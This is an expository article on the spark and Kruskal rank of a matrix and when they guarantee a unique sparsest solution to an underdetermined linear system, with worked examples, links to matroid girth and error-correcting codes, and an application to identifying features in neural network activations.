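# Spark, Kruskal rank and the uniqueness of sparse solutions to underdetermined linear systems

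## Underdetermined systems and the sparsest solution

A system of linear equations is underdetermined when it has more unknowns than equations. Such a system has either no solution or infinitely many. Requiring the solution to have only a few nonzero entries rules out most candidates and sometimes leaves exactly one. Whether such a sparse solution is unique depends on the columns of the system's matrix, and in particular on the matrix's spark, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent.

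Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, describe this as an elementary problem that mathematicians had only recently explored in depth, although the rest of the subject looks settled. Much of the interest came from signal processing. A magnetic resonance scanner collects measurements slowly, but if the image can be described with a few building blocks from a suitable set, far fewer measurements than pixels may be enough to recover it. According to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), this cuts scanning time by a factor of six or more in certain cases. The same algebra has since appeared in research on neural networks, where the numbers inside a model may be sums of a few building blocks from a very large set.

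### Why there are infinitely many solutions

Let A be a matrix with d rows and n columns, where n is larger than d, and let y be a vector of d numbers. Solving Ax = y means finding coefficients, the entries of x, for which the weighted sum of A's columns equals y. A is called a dictionary because its columns are the elements used to build y. Bruckstein and colleagues give a typical example, a dictionary that combines d sinusoids with d wavelets and so has twice as many columns as rows. Sinusoids suit musical sounds with strong harmonics, wavelets suit images with sharp edges, and a real signal may contain both kinds of structure. Every signal of length d can be built from this dictionary in many ways, and the hope is that one of them uses only a few columns.

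The surplus of recipes comes from dependence among the columns. Consider the system Az = 0. Each equation fixes at most one unknown in terms of the others, so d equations leave at least n − d unknowns free. Setting one of the free unknowns to 1 produces a vector z that is not zero and still satisfies Az = 0. Such a z is a null vector. It amounts to a linear dependence: a combination of columns, with coefficients not all zero, that cancels exactly. Now suppose that x solves Ax = y. For any number c,

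A(x + cz) = Ax + cAz = y + 0 = y,

so x + cz is a solution as well, and there is one for every value of c. The argument also runs backwards. If Ax = y and Ax′ = y, subtraction gives A(x − x′) = 0, which means that any two different solutions differ by a null vector. Anyone who has one solution and all the null vectors therefore has every solution.

All this assumes that the system has a solution. It has none if, for example, a row of A is all zeros and the corresponding entry of y is nonzero. Bruckstein and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that A has full rank, meaning that some d of its columns are linearly independent. The system then has at least one solution for every y.

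Two equations in three unknowns are enough to see the pattern:

p + r = 3 and q + r = 3.

The columns of the matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The solutions are (3 − r, 3 − r, r), one for each value of r, and any two of them differ by a multiple of the null vector (1, 1, −1). This vector is in the null space because the first two columns add up to the third.

### Counting nonzero entries

The support of a vector is the set of positions at which it is nonzero. Its sparsity count is the number of positions in the support, and a vector is k-sparse if its count is at most k. A sparsest solution of Ax = y is a solution with the smallest count, and there may be more than one. In the small system above, r = 3 gives the solution (0, 0, 3), which has support {3} and count 1. Every other solution has at least two nonzero entries.

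The number of nonzero entries in x is usually written ‖x‖₀ and called the ℓ0 norm, but Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) note in *Compressive Sensing* that it is neither a norm nor a quasinorm. Doubling a nonzero vector would double any norm or quasinorm, but it leaves the count unchanged. The notation comes from the limit of the sum of the pth powers of the entries' absolute values as p shrinks to zero, where each nonzero entry contributes 1 and each zero contributes nothing.

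Unlike the solution of smallest Euclidean length, the sparsest solution need not be unique. A solvable system has exactly one solution of smallest length, because the midpoint of two different solutions of equal length would be a shorter solution. For the small system this minimum-length solution is (1, 1, 2), which has no zero entries. The midpoint argument doesn't work for sparsity, because the midpoint of two solutions can have more nonzero entries than either. For example, changing the second equation to q + r = 1 makes the solutions (3 − r, 1 − r, r). Three of them, (3, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (0, −2, 3), have two nonzero entries, and none has fewer. The midpoint of the first two, (2.5, 0.5, 0.5), has three.

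### Uniqueness, search and origin

Discussions of sparse solutions often merge three questions: whether the sparsest solution is unique, whether an algorithm can find it, and whether it is the vector that produced y.

For the same matrix, the sparsest solution can be unique for one right-hand side and not for another. In the small system, (3, 3) has one sparsest solution and (3, 1) has three. A guarantee that covers every right-hand side must therefore limit k, because different k-sparse vectors are certain to give different y only when k is at most some bound, which is 1 here. The problem is hard only because the support is unknown. If it were known, as *Mathematics of Data Science* remarks, the task would be trivial, since only k unknowns would remain in d equations. The k-sparse vectors with unknown support do not form a linear subspace, because the sum of two of them can have as many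 as 2k nonzero entries.

The direct way to find the sparsest solution is to go through the possible supports and solve a small system for each. With 1,000 columns and 10 nonzero entries, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ supports. Finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. Efficient algorithms do succeed under two well-known conditions, but *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* (Tillmann and Pfetsch, 2012) shows that computing the best constants for which a given matrix meets them is also NP-hard.

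The standard way to avoid the search is to minimise the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, instead of the number of nonzero entries. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Chou and colleagues prove that ℓ1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse vector if and only if every nonzero null vector, on every choice of k positions, has a smaller sum of absolute values on those positions than on the rest. The null vector (1, 1, −1) meets this condition for k = 1, since 1 is less than 2, but not for k = 2. Accordingly, ℓ1 minimisation on the right-hand side (3, 3) returns (0, 0, 3), the sparsest solution. On (3, 1) it returns (2, 0, 1), whose absolute values sum to 3, compared with 4 and 5 for the other two solutions with two nonzero entries. If the data came from (3, 1, 0), this answer is wrong even though it correctly minimises the ℓ1 norm.

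The sparsest solution may not be the vector that generated the measurements. Chou and colleagues write the measurements as y = Ax⋆, where x⋆ is the generating vector, and *Mathematics of Data Science* introduces the search for the sparsest solution with the "hope" that the result is x⋆. Lahtinen (2026), in *On Unbiased Parameter Estimation and Signal Reconstruction*, explicitly replaces the question of which of the infinitely many solutions is correct with the question of which is sparsest. The answers can differ even when the sparsest solution is unique and easy to find. For example, if (3, 3, 0) generated the right-hand side (3, 3), any competent algorithm will still find the unique sparsest solution, (0, 0, 3), which has no nonzero positions in common with the generating vector. Identifying the sparsest solution with the generating vector requires the assumption that the generating vector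 was itself sparse enough for uniqueness to apply to it, which neither the equations nor more computing power can establish.

### Reading features off an activation

An activation is the vector of d numbers that a layer of a neural network computes for one input. Under a widely used hypothesis, the network represents each concept by a fixed feature direction in this d-dimensional space, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this hypothesis as a useful approximation, not a universal law. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rebuild each activation from a few columns of a learned dictionary, and these columns serve as candidate feature directions.

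If a layer has more features than dimensions, its activation y = Ax gives an underdetermined system for x, where the columns of A are the feature directions and the entries of x are the feature strengths. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts the thousands of dimensions in a layer with the millions of concepts that a network seems to represent, and names compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse vectors from few linear measurements, as the nearest classical analogue. Someone who inspects the network sees y and wants x, so the question is whether the activation alone determines which features are active.

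Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that uniqueness fails for some dictionaries: for any continuous encoder (the part of the autoencoder that turns an activation into coefficients), there is another that rebuilds the activations just as accurately but selects different active columns on a nonnegligible share of inputs. They also suspect that the usual encoder, little more than one matrix multiplication followed by a rule that keeps the largest entries, is too simple to find the solutions that sparse coding theory describes. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, analyse a similarly simple readout for features that are either on or off, and derive a computable criterion for the sparsity levels at which it recovers the support in the worst case.

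Nelson and colleagues observe that nobody can test agreement with a network's true concepts without access to them, so they measure whether separate training runs agree with each other. Such agreement is necessary for recovering the true concepts, but it does not show that the runs have recovered them. One simple reason, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. In the small system, if the first two columns are only ever active together and in equal amounts, the data look exactly as they would if a single feature pointed along the third column.

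Compressed sensing also assumes that the dictionary is known. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for neural networks, where the dictionary has to be learned from the activations. A wide learned dictionary supplies candidate directions, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that its width does not establish that the network itself uses them. A known dictionary is therefore the easier case, and if the active features are ambiguous even then, having to learn the dictionary cannot remove the ambiguity.

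### A dictionary with four rows and five columns

A dictionary with d = 4 and n = 5 gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. Its columns a0 to a4 are (1, t, t², t³) for t = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

| Row | a0 | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| t² | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| t³ | 0 | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 |

Suppose that two features are active, those with directions a1 and a3, each with strength 4. The activation is

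y = 4a1 + 4a3 = (4, 4, 4, 4) + (4, 12, 36, 108) = (8, 16, 40, 112).

The coefficient vector behind it is x = (0, 4, 0, 4, 0), which is 2-sparse. An observer who has only the dictionary and the four numbers 8, 16, 40 and 112 has to recover x. This means finding five weights, one at each of the points t = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, such that the weights sum to 8, the weights times t sum to 16, the weights times t² sum to 40, and the weights times t³ sum to 112. Five unknowns in four equations guarantee a nonzero null vector, so infinitely many other sets of weights meet all four conditions. The question is whether any of those sets is also sparse.

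No multiple of a single column equals y = (8, 16, 40, 112). The first entry of every column is 1, so the coefficient would have to be 8, and matching the second entry would then require t = 2. But 8a2 = (8, 16, 32, 64), which agrees with y only in the first two entries. Every solution therefore uses at least two columns, and x, which uses exactly two, is a sparsest solution. This argument does not settle whether x is the only sparsest solution, or whether some combination of three columns also produces y.

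With five columns, there are nine other pairs and ten triples, few enough to test by hand. The same check is infeasible for a dictionary with thousands of columns, and it would have to be repeated for every new y. A guarantee that covers every y has to come from the columns themselves, specifically from the smallest number of them that form a linearly dependent set.

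## Spark and Kruskal rank

The spark of a matrix A is the smallest number of columns of A that are linearly dependent. The Kruskal rank of A is the largest number r such that every set of r columns of A is linearly independent. If the columns of A are linearly dependent, as those of a dictionary always are, the spark equals the Kruskal rank plus one.

In both definitions, a set of columns means a set of column positions. If the same vector appears in positions 2 and 5, it counts as two columns, which are linearly dependent because their difference is zero.

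### Why the numbers differ by one

The spark is also the smallest number of nonzero entries in any nonzero null vector. *spark of a matrix* (kammerer, 2013) notes this alongside the definition by columns. Suppose z is a nonzero null vector with s nonzero entries. Then Az = 0 is a linear dependence among the s columns at those positions, so the spark is at most s. For the other direction, take a smallest dependent set of columns. Some combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, gives the zero vector. None of the coefficients is zero, because dropping a column with coefficient zero would leave a smaller dependent set. Putting the coefficients at the positions of their columns and zeros elsewhere gives a null vector with exactly as many nonzero entries as the spark.

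The spark equals the Kruskal rank plus one. To prove this, let s be the spark, which is the size of the smallest dependent set of columns. Every set of s − 1 columns is then independent, so the Kruskal rank is at least s − 1. Some set of s columns is dependent, and it stays dependent when more columns are added, because the added columns can take the coefficient zero. So for every r from s up to n, at least one set of r columns is dependent, and the Kruskal rank is exactly s − 1.

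The spark is one more than the Kruskal rank, which matters when converting conditions between the two literatures. For example, the half-spark bound requires k to be less than half the spark, which is equivalent to 2k being at most the Kruskal rank.

### Some columns or every column

*On the uniqueness of multilinear decomposition of N-way arrays* (Sidiropoulos and Bro, 2000) defines ordinary rank and Kruskal rank side by side. A matrix has rank r if at least one set of r columns is independent and no set of r + 1 columns is. It has Kruskal rank r if every set of r columns is independent and at least one set of r + 1 columns is not. The Kruskal rank therefore never exceeds the rank, and the rank never exceeds the number of rows, d, so a dictionary's spark is at most its rank plus one and at most d + 1.

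Skrzyński (2014), in *A note on spark varieties*, contrasts spark with rank using dependent sets of columns. For any k up to n, the spark is at most k when some set of k columns is dependent, and the rank is less than k when every set of k columns is dependent.

A matrix in Elad, in *Sparse & Redundant Representation Modeling of Images*, a set of lecture slides, has four rows and five columns:

e1 = (1, 0, 0, 0), e2 = (0, 1, 0, 0), e3 = (0, 0, 1, 0), e4 = (0, 0, 0, 1), f = (1, 1, 0, 0).

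Its rank is 4, because e1, e2, e3 and e4 are independent. Its spark is 3, because no column is zero and no two are parallel, but e1 + e2 = f. Its Kruskal rank is therefore 2. One cannot tell from the full rank that the right-hand side (1, 1, 0, 0) could come from e1 and e2 together or from f alone.

The dictionary with columns a0 to a4, where the column for t is (1, t, t², t³), has the same size and also has rank 4. To see this, note that a combination of its rows lists the values of a polynomial of degree at most 3 at t = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Such a polynomial has at most three roots unless all its coefficients are zero, so the four rows are independent. With five columns and rank 4, all null vectors are multiples of a single one, which is (1, −4, 6, −4, 1):

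a0 − 4a1 + 6a2 − 4a3 + a4 = 0.

In the second row, for example, the sum is 0 − 4 + 12 − 12 + 4 = 0. Every null vector has five nonzero entries, so any four columns are independent. The spark is 5, the largest possible with four rows, and the Kruskal rank is 4. Two 4 × 5 matrices of rank 4 can therefore have different sparks, such as 3 and 5.

Gaussian elimination finds the rank quickly, whereas computing the spark is NP-hard in general.

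### Zero, parallel and independent columns

A zero column is a dependent set on its own, because 1 times the zero vector is zero. A matrix therefore has spark 1 and Kruskal rank 0 exactly when it has a zero column. The coefficient of a zero column has no effect on y, so it cannot be recovered from y.

If no column is zero, the spark is 2 exactly when two columns are parallel, meaning that one is a multiple, possibly negative, of the other. For example, the columns v and −v add up to zero, and 3v can be written using v with coefficient 3 or −v with coefficient −3. If an application allows only nonnegative coefficients, the second representation is ruled out, but the spark is still 2 because its definition does not restrict signs.

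Sources give different lower limits for the spark because some exclude zero columns. Elad's lecture *Sparse Representations of Signals* (2004) gives the range as 2 to the rank plus one, since it assumes that every column has norm 1. Bruckstein and colleagues don't assume this in their definition, so their range starts at 1.

Sources also disagree about the spark of a matrix whose columns are all independent, because it has no dependent set of columns to count. A dictionary has more columns than rows, so its columns are never all independent, but the columns in a part of it can be. The Kruskal rank is then n. Skrzyński and Kammerer define the spark as the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of the sizes of all dependent sets, which is infinity by convention when there are none. Some references use d + 1 instead. In one of their proofs, Sidiropoulos and Bro set the smallest number of dependent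 columns to n + 1, which keeps it one above the Kruskal rank.

Each choice has a cost, as two independent columns with four entries each show:

| Spark when all n columns are independent | Value for d = 4, n = 2 | Equal to Kruskal rank plus one? | Can adding a column raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | Infinity | No | No |
| d + 1 | 5 | Only if n = d | No |
| n + 1 | 3 | Yes | Yes |

When all columns of a matrix are independent, infinity is the best value of the spark for studying unique solutions. A system with such a matrix has at most one solution, however many nonzero entries that solution has, and no finite spark expresses this. For the 4 × 4 identity matrix, for example, both finite conventions give a spark of 5. The half-spark bound would then guarantee uniqueness only for vectors with at most two nonzero entries, although Ax determines every x.

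### Operations that preserve the spark

Multiplying A on the left by an invertible d × d matrix M leaves the spark unchanged. Because M is invertible, MAz = 0 exactly when Az = 0, so the two matrices have the same null vectors and therefore the same spark. In a neural network, rotating the activation space or describing it in another basis therefore does not change the spark of the feature directions.

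This invariance also simplifies calculation. Applying the inverse of the matrix with columns a0, a1, a2 and a3 to the dictionary turns these four columns into e1, e2, e3 and e4. The last column, a4 = −a0 + 4a1 − 6a2 + 4a3, becomes (−1, 4, −6, 4). Elad's matrix has the same form, with last column (1, 1, 0, 0). Cancelling the last column of such a matrix requires one other column for each of its nonzero entries, so the spark is one more than the number of those entries, which gives 5 for the dictionary and 3 for Elad's matrix.

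Multiplying each column by its own nonzero factor doesn't change the spark either. If column j is multiplied by c, dividing the jth entry of a null vector by c gives a null vector of the new matrix with the same number of nonzero entries. Reordering the columns also leaves the spark unchanged, because it only reorders the entries of each null vector. *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) defines Kruskal rank for points in projective space, where a vector and its nonzero multiples are the same point, so scaling does not arise. For these points, a Kruskal rank of at least 2 means that no two coincide, and a Kruskal rank of at least 3 means that, in addition, no three lie on a line.

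Combining columns with each other can change the spark. In Elad's matrix, subtracting e1 and e2 from f turns f into a zero column, which lowers the spark from 3 to 1. The rank remains 4, as it does under every invertible column operation.

Invertible maps preserve the spark, so it cannot distinguish columns at a wide angle from columns that are almost parallel. The columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have spark 3, and so do (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.001), even though (1, 0) and (1, 0.001) are nearly equal. Elad therefore also defines a relaxed spark with tolerance η, which is the smallest number of columns that some coefficient vector of length 1 can combine into a vector of length at most η. With η = 0 this is the ordinary spark, and raising η never increases it. In the nearly parallel example, a tolerance of 0.001 lowers it to 2.

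Adding a column to a dictionary, such as a new candidate feature, never raises the spark, because every dependent set of old columns is still in the new dictionary. The spark falls if the new column is a combination of few enough old ones. For example, adding a0 + a1 = (2, 1, 1, 1) to the five columns a0 to a4 lowers the spark from 5 to 3. Adding a row never lowers the spark, because every null vector of the taller matrix is also a null vector of the original.

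### Kruskal, k-rank and spark

Joseph Kruskal used the property in a 1977 paper on three-way arrays, which are tables of numbers with three indices. He proved that certain conditions on three matrices make the decomposition of such an array into simple terms essentially unique. According to Rhodes, a latent-class model motivated the work. In such a model, an unobserved category accounts for patterns in the observed data. Sidiropoulos and Bro describe the concept as implicit in Kruskal's paper and credit the name "k-rank", with k for Kruskal, to a 1984 chapter by Richard Harshman and Margaret Lundy on factor analysis of three-way data.

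Signal processing researchers reached the same idea by studying sparse solutions. In 1997 Irina Gorodnitsky and Bhaskar Rao used what they called the unique representation property, which a matrix with d rows has if every d of its columns are linearly independent. Such a matrix is said here to have full spark. The spark also distinguishes among matrices that lack the property. Bruckstein and colleagues credit Gorodnitsky and Rao with showing how important this kind of independence is for unique sparse solutions.

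David Donoho and Michael Elad introduced the name "spark" in a 2003 paper, and kammerer explains it as a fusion of "sparse" and "rank". Elad acknowledges the older Kruskal rank in his lectures but gives different accounts of it. In a footnote to his 2004 slides, he dates it to 1977 and says that it has the same definition as the spark, although the two differ by one. In his slides on image modeling, he says that Kruskal defined "something similar" in 1989. That wording is more accurate, but the date is too late and probably refers to a book chapter in which Kruskal returned to the subject.

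### The girth of a matroid

Bruckstein and colleagues point out that the spark has counterparts in matroid theory and coding theory. A matroid is a finite set together with a list of its subsets that count as independent, where the list satisfies a few rules modelled on linear independence. Every matrix gives a linear matroid, whose set consists of the column positions and whose independent subsets are those with linearly independent columns. A circuit is a dependent set that becomes independent when any one member is removed, and the girth of a matroid is the size of its smallest circuit. A smallest dependent set is always a circuit, because removing any member leaves a smaller set, which must be independent. The girth of the linear matroid is therefore the spark of the matrix.

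The word "girth" comes from graph theory, where it means the length of a graph's shortest cycle. This length is also the spark of a matrix with one row for each vertex and one column for each edge. Each column has a 1 at one end of its edge, a −1 at the other and zeros elsewhere. The columns for the edges of a cycle are dependent, because they sum to zero once the sign is changed for each edge that points backwards around the cycle. The columns for a set of edges without a cycle are independent. Such a set must contain an edge with an end that no other edge in the set touches, so in any combination of the columns that equals zero, the coefficient of that edge is zero. Removing the edge and repeating the argument shows that all the coefficients are zero. The spark is 3 for a square with one diagonal and 4 for a square without diagonals. A graph without cycles has infinite girth by the usual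 convention, just as a matrix with independent columns has infinite spark.

### The minimum distance of a code

An error-correcting code is a set of words chosen so that a receiver can detect and correct a few wrong digits. In a binary linear code, the words are the vectors z of zeros and ones that satisfy Hz = 0, where H is the code's parity-check matrix and all arithmetic is modulo 2. The distance between two words is the number of positions at which they differ, and the code's minimum distance is the smallest distance between any two different words. The difference of two code words is also a code word, so the minimum distance is the smallest number of ones in a nonzero code word. The nonzero code words are the nonzero vectors in the null space of H, so the minimum distance equals the spark of H in arithmetic modulo 2.

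The parity-check matrix of the Hamming code of length 7 has as its columns the seven nonzero triples of zeros and ones:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The columns are nonzero and all different. Two nonzero columns are dependent in binary arithmetic only if they are equal, so every pair is independent. But 100 + 010 + 110 = 000, so the spark and the minimum distance are both 3.

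As a result, the code can correct one wrong digit. Suppose the sender transmits the code word z and the receiver gets z + e, where e has a one at each position with an error. The receiver computes H(z + e) = Hz + He = He. If the only error is at position 5, the result is 101, the fifth column of H. The columns are all different, so the receiver knows which digit to flip. Errors at positions 1 and 2 give 100 + 010 = 110, the same result as a single error at position 4. Finding e from He means finding a sparse solution of an underdetermined system with three equations and seven unknowns.

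The choice of arithmetic can decide whether columns are dependent. Take the columns 110, 101 and 011 of the Hamming matrix and suppose that a combination with coefficients a, b and c gives zero. The three rows require

a + b = 0, a + c = 0 and b + c = 0.

The first two equations give b = c = −a, so the third becomes −2a = 0. Over the real numbers, this forces a = b = c = 0, so the columns are independent. Modulo 2, −2a is zero for every a, so a = b = c = 1 is a solution: 110 + 101 + 011 = 000. If we add 111 as a fourth column, the binary spark is still 3, but the real spark is 4, because any three of the columns are independent over the real numbers and 110 + 101 + 011 = 2 × 111.

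For an integer matrix, the spark modulo 2 is at most the real spark. A smallest real dependence among the columns can be written with integer coefficients that have no common factor. At least one coefficient is then odd, so the relation remains a dependence modulo 2, possibly with fewer columns. The minimum distance of a binary code is therefore a lower bound on the spark of its parity-check matrix over the real numbers. For the full Hamming matrix, the minimum distance and the real spark are both 3, since 100 + 010 − 110 = 000 also holds in real arithmetic.

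## The uniqueness theorem and its proof

If a solution of Ax = y has fewer than spark(A)/2 nonzero entries, every other solution has more. The proof only requires subtracting one solution from the other and counting nonzero entries. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, credits this result to Gorodnitsky and Rao (1997) and Donoho and Elad (2003).

### A single sparse solution

Let s be the spark of A. Suppose that x solves Ax = y and has fewer than s/2 nonzero entries, and let x′ be any other solution.

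1. A(x − x′) = Ax − Ax′ = y − y = 0, because x and x′ solve the same system.
2. x − x′ is not the zero vector, because x and x′ are different. It is therefore a null vector.
3. ‖x − x′‖₀ ≥ s, because the spark is the smallest number of nonzero entries in any null vector.
4. ‖x‖₀ + ‖x′‖₀ ≥ ‖x − x′‖₀, because an entry of x − x′ can be nonzero only where x or x′ is nonzero.
5. ‖x′‖₀ ≥ s − ‖x‖₀ > s/2 > ‖x‖₀. The first inequality combines lines 3 and 4, and the other two use the assumption that x has fewer than s/2 nonzero entries.

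Only line 5 uses the sparsity of x. The first four lines apply to any two different solutions and show that they have at least s nonzero entries in total. If one solution has far fewer than s nonzero entries, every other solution must therefore have many more. For example, if the spark is 101 and x has 10 nonzero entries, every other solution has at least 91.

The theorem applies directly to the activation y = (8, 16, 40, 112). The dictionary with columns a0 to a4 has spark 5, and y = 4a1 + 4a3 uses two columns. Since 2 is less than 2.5, this is the only sparsest solution, and nobody has to test the other nine pairs. Every other solution uses at least three columns, and one of them uses exactly three. To find it, write the null vector (1, −4, 6, −4, 1) as a relation among the columns and move the negative terms to the other side:

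a0 + 6a2 + a4 = 4a1 + 4a3 = (8, 16, 40, 112).

The sum on the left has three terms, which is more than 2.5, so the theorem does not certify it. Adding multiples of the null vector to (0, 4, 0, 4, 0) gives the complete set of solutions:

(c, 4 − 4c, 6c, 4 − 4c, c), one for each number c.

The solution has two nonzero entries for c = 0, three for c = 1 and five for every other c.

### All k-sparse vectors at once

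A guarantee that holds before anyone has seen y must cover every k-sparse vector. For a dictionary A and a whole number k of at least 1, the following four conditions are equivalent:

- (a) No two different k-sparse vectors x and x′ satisfy Ax = Ax′.
- (b) The spark of A is greater than 2k.
- (c) The Kruskal rank of A is at least 2k.
- (d) No null vector of A has 2k or fewer nonzero entries.

Condition (a) is called uniform uniqueness because it holds for all supports and all coefficients. When it holds, every k-sparse x is the unique sparsest solution of Az = Ax, since any solution at least as sparse would also be k-sparse. De Castro and Gribonval (2026) prove the equivalence in *Sparsity and High Dimensions* using the null space, as follows.

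Conditions (b), (c) and (d) are equivalent because the spark equals both the smallest number of nonzero entries in any nonzero vector in the null space and the Kruskal rank plus one.

Condition (d) implies (a) because if two different k-sparse vectors had the same image, their difference would be a nonzero null vector with at most 2k nonzero entries.

For the converse, suppose (d) fails. Then some nonzero null vector z has at most 2k nonzero entries. Divide its support into two parts of at most k positions each. Let u agree with z on one part and be zero elsewhere, and let v agree with −z on the other part and be zero elsewhere. Then z = u − v, and Az = 0 gives Au = Av. Both u and v are k-sparse, and they are different because z is not zero, so (a) fails as well. In the example, the split gives u = (1, 0, 6, 0, 1) and v = (0, 4, 0, 4, 0), the two solutions found above.

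The half-spark bound therefore cannot be improved as a guarantee for all k-sparse vectors, although many individual vectors with more nonzero entries than it allows are still unique sparsest solutions.

### Even and odd spark

The largest k that satisfies the bound is half the Kruskal rank, rounded down. How uniqueness fails at the next value of k depends on whether the spark is even or odd.

If the spark s is even, a shortest null vector splits into two vectors with s/2 nonzero entries each, which is an exact tie. No third solution can be sparser, because a solution with fewer than s/2 nonzero entries would force all the others to have more than s/2. Deleting the last row and the last column of the example dictionary gives a case with spark 4:

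(1, 0, 0) + 3(1, 2, 4) = 3(1, 1, 1) + (1, 3, 9) = (4, 6, 12).

This right-hand side has two sparsest solutions with no column in common.

If the spark s is odd, the parts have (s + 1)/2 and (s − 1)/2 nonzero entries. The shorter part has fewer than s/2, so it is the unique sparsest solution. This is why 4a1 + 4a3 is sparser than a0 + 6a2 + a4.

| Spark | Largest guaranteed k | Most even split of a shortest null vector | Outcome |
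|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 and 1 | Sparser rival |
| 4 | 1 | 2 and 2 | Tie |
| 5 | 2 | 3 and 2 | Sparser rival |
| 6 | 2 | 3 and 3 | Tie |

Kutyniok (2012), in *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing*, words the equivalence in terms of sparsest solutions: the spark exceeds 2k if and only if every sparsest solution with at most k nonzero entries is the only sparsest one. With an odd spark, the unequal split does not disprove uniqueness in this sense, because its shorter part has no rival of the same size. Two vectors that share a column can still tie, however. Adding a2 to both sides of the example gives

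a0 + 7a2 + a4 = 4a1 + a2 + 4a3,

with three terms on each side, and no solution for this right-hand side has fewer.

### At most half the number of rows

The Kruskal rank is at most d, and uniform uniqueness requires it to be at least 2k. This gives 2k ≤ d, or

k ≤ ⌊d/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With four rows, k can be at most 2, and a fifth row does not raise this limit. The number of columns does not appear in it.

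De Castro and Gribonval interpret the same inequality as a requirement of at least 2k measurements (rows) for uniform uniqueness of k-sparse vectors. They also prove that 2k rows can be enough for any number of columns. Their dictionary follows the pattern of the example, with columns (1, t, t², …, t²ᵏ⁻¹) and a different t for each column.

Elad (2010), in *Five Lectures on Sparse and Redundant Representations Modelling of Images*, notes that a signal built from three columns takes six numbers to describe, three positions and three coefficients. In general, a k-sparse vector takes 2k numbers, the same as the minimum number of rows. The factor of 2 in the theorem's proof comes from comparing two k-sparse vectors, whose difference can have 2k nonzero entries, and not from this count.

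### Why counting certifies a global optimum

Comparing a solution's number of nonzero entries with the spark can prove that no other solution is sparser. Bruckstein and colleagues remark that in most combinatorial problems, one can only hope to check that a solution is locally optimal, meaning that no simple change improves it.

Every other solution is x plus a nonzero null vector, which has at least s nonzero entries because s is the spark. If x has k nonzero entries, it can cancel at most k of these, so the other solution has at least s − k nonzero entries. This bound holds whichever columns the other solution uses, so the proof does not need to go through the possible supports.

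The alternative is to search through the possible supports. Elad considers a dictionary with 2,000 columns and a solution known to have 15 nonzero entries. At one nanosecond per support, testing every set of 15 columns would take about 7.5 × 10²⁰ years. If the spark is known to exceed 30, one matrix multiplication is enough to check whether a candidate with 15 nonzero entries solves the system. If it does, it is the sparsest solution, because 15 is less than half the spark.

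The test can confirm that a solution is the unique sparsest one, but it cannot rule this out. For example, when y = a0 + a1 + a2, the solution that uses these three columns fails the test but is still the unique sparsest. The test also requires the spark, which is NP-hard to compute, although the same value works for every y.

A lower bound on the spark can be used in place of the spark itself. Bruckstein and colleagues use the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute value of the cosine of the angle between two columns, and prove that the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. A solution with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 nonzero entries is therefore the unique sparsest one. This condition is easy to check but can be much weaker than the spark condition. In the example dictionary, a3 and a4 are nearly parallel, so μ ≈ 0.996 and the coherence condition guarantees uniqueness only for solutions with a single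 nonzero entry, while the spark condition also guarantees it for 4a1 + 4a3.

Between Gorodnitsky and Rao's 1997 paper and Donoho and Elad's 2003 paper, Donoho and Huo proved the first uniqueness results for pairs of orthonormal bases. Elad and Bruckstein (2002), in *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases*, improved the uniqueness bound by a factor of up to two. They showed that the coefficients of a nonzero signal in the two bases have at least 2/μ nonzero entries in total. A nonzero null vector of the combined dictionary contains the coefficients of one signal in both bases, up to a sign, so it also has at least 2/μ nonzero entries. Any representation with fewer than 1/μ nonzero entries is therefore unique. For spikes and sinusoids, this bound is √d.

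### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the dictionary A. Line 1 of the proof subtracts Ax′ from Ax to get A(x − x′) = 0, which works only if both solutions use the same dictionary. Someone free to choose the dictionary could include y as a column and represent any nonzero y with a single coefficient.

The theorem also assumes that y is exact. If y may contain an error of length up to ε, then x and x′ are both acceptable whenever Ax and Ax′ lie within ε of y. A(x − x′) can then have any length up to 2ε, but the spark restricts only vectors that A sends exactly to zero. For example, the dictionary with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.001) has spark 3, so the theorem guarantees uniqueness for k = 1. Yet if y is the first column, an error of 0.001 in its second entry is enough to turn it into the third.

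For noisy data, Elad therefore asks for a stable solution, one that stays close to the true vector, instead of a unique one. In *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) observe that finding sparse representations is in general unstable under noise, but show that stable recovery is possible if the signal has a sufficiently sparse representation and the dictionary has a favorable structure. A large spark does not guarantee that structure. De Castro and Gribonval warn that dictionaries with columns of the form (1, t, t², …) are notoriously ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in y can cause large errors in x, even though their spark is as large as possible.

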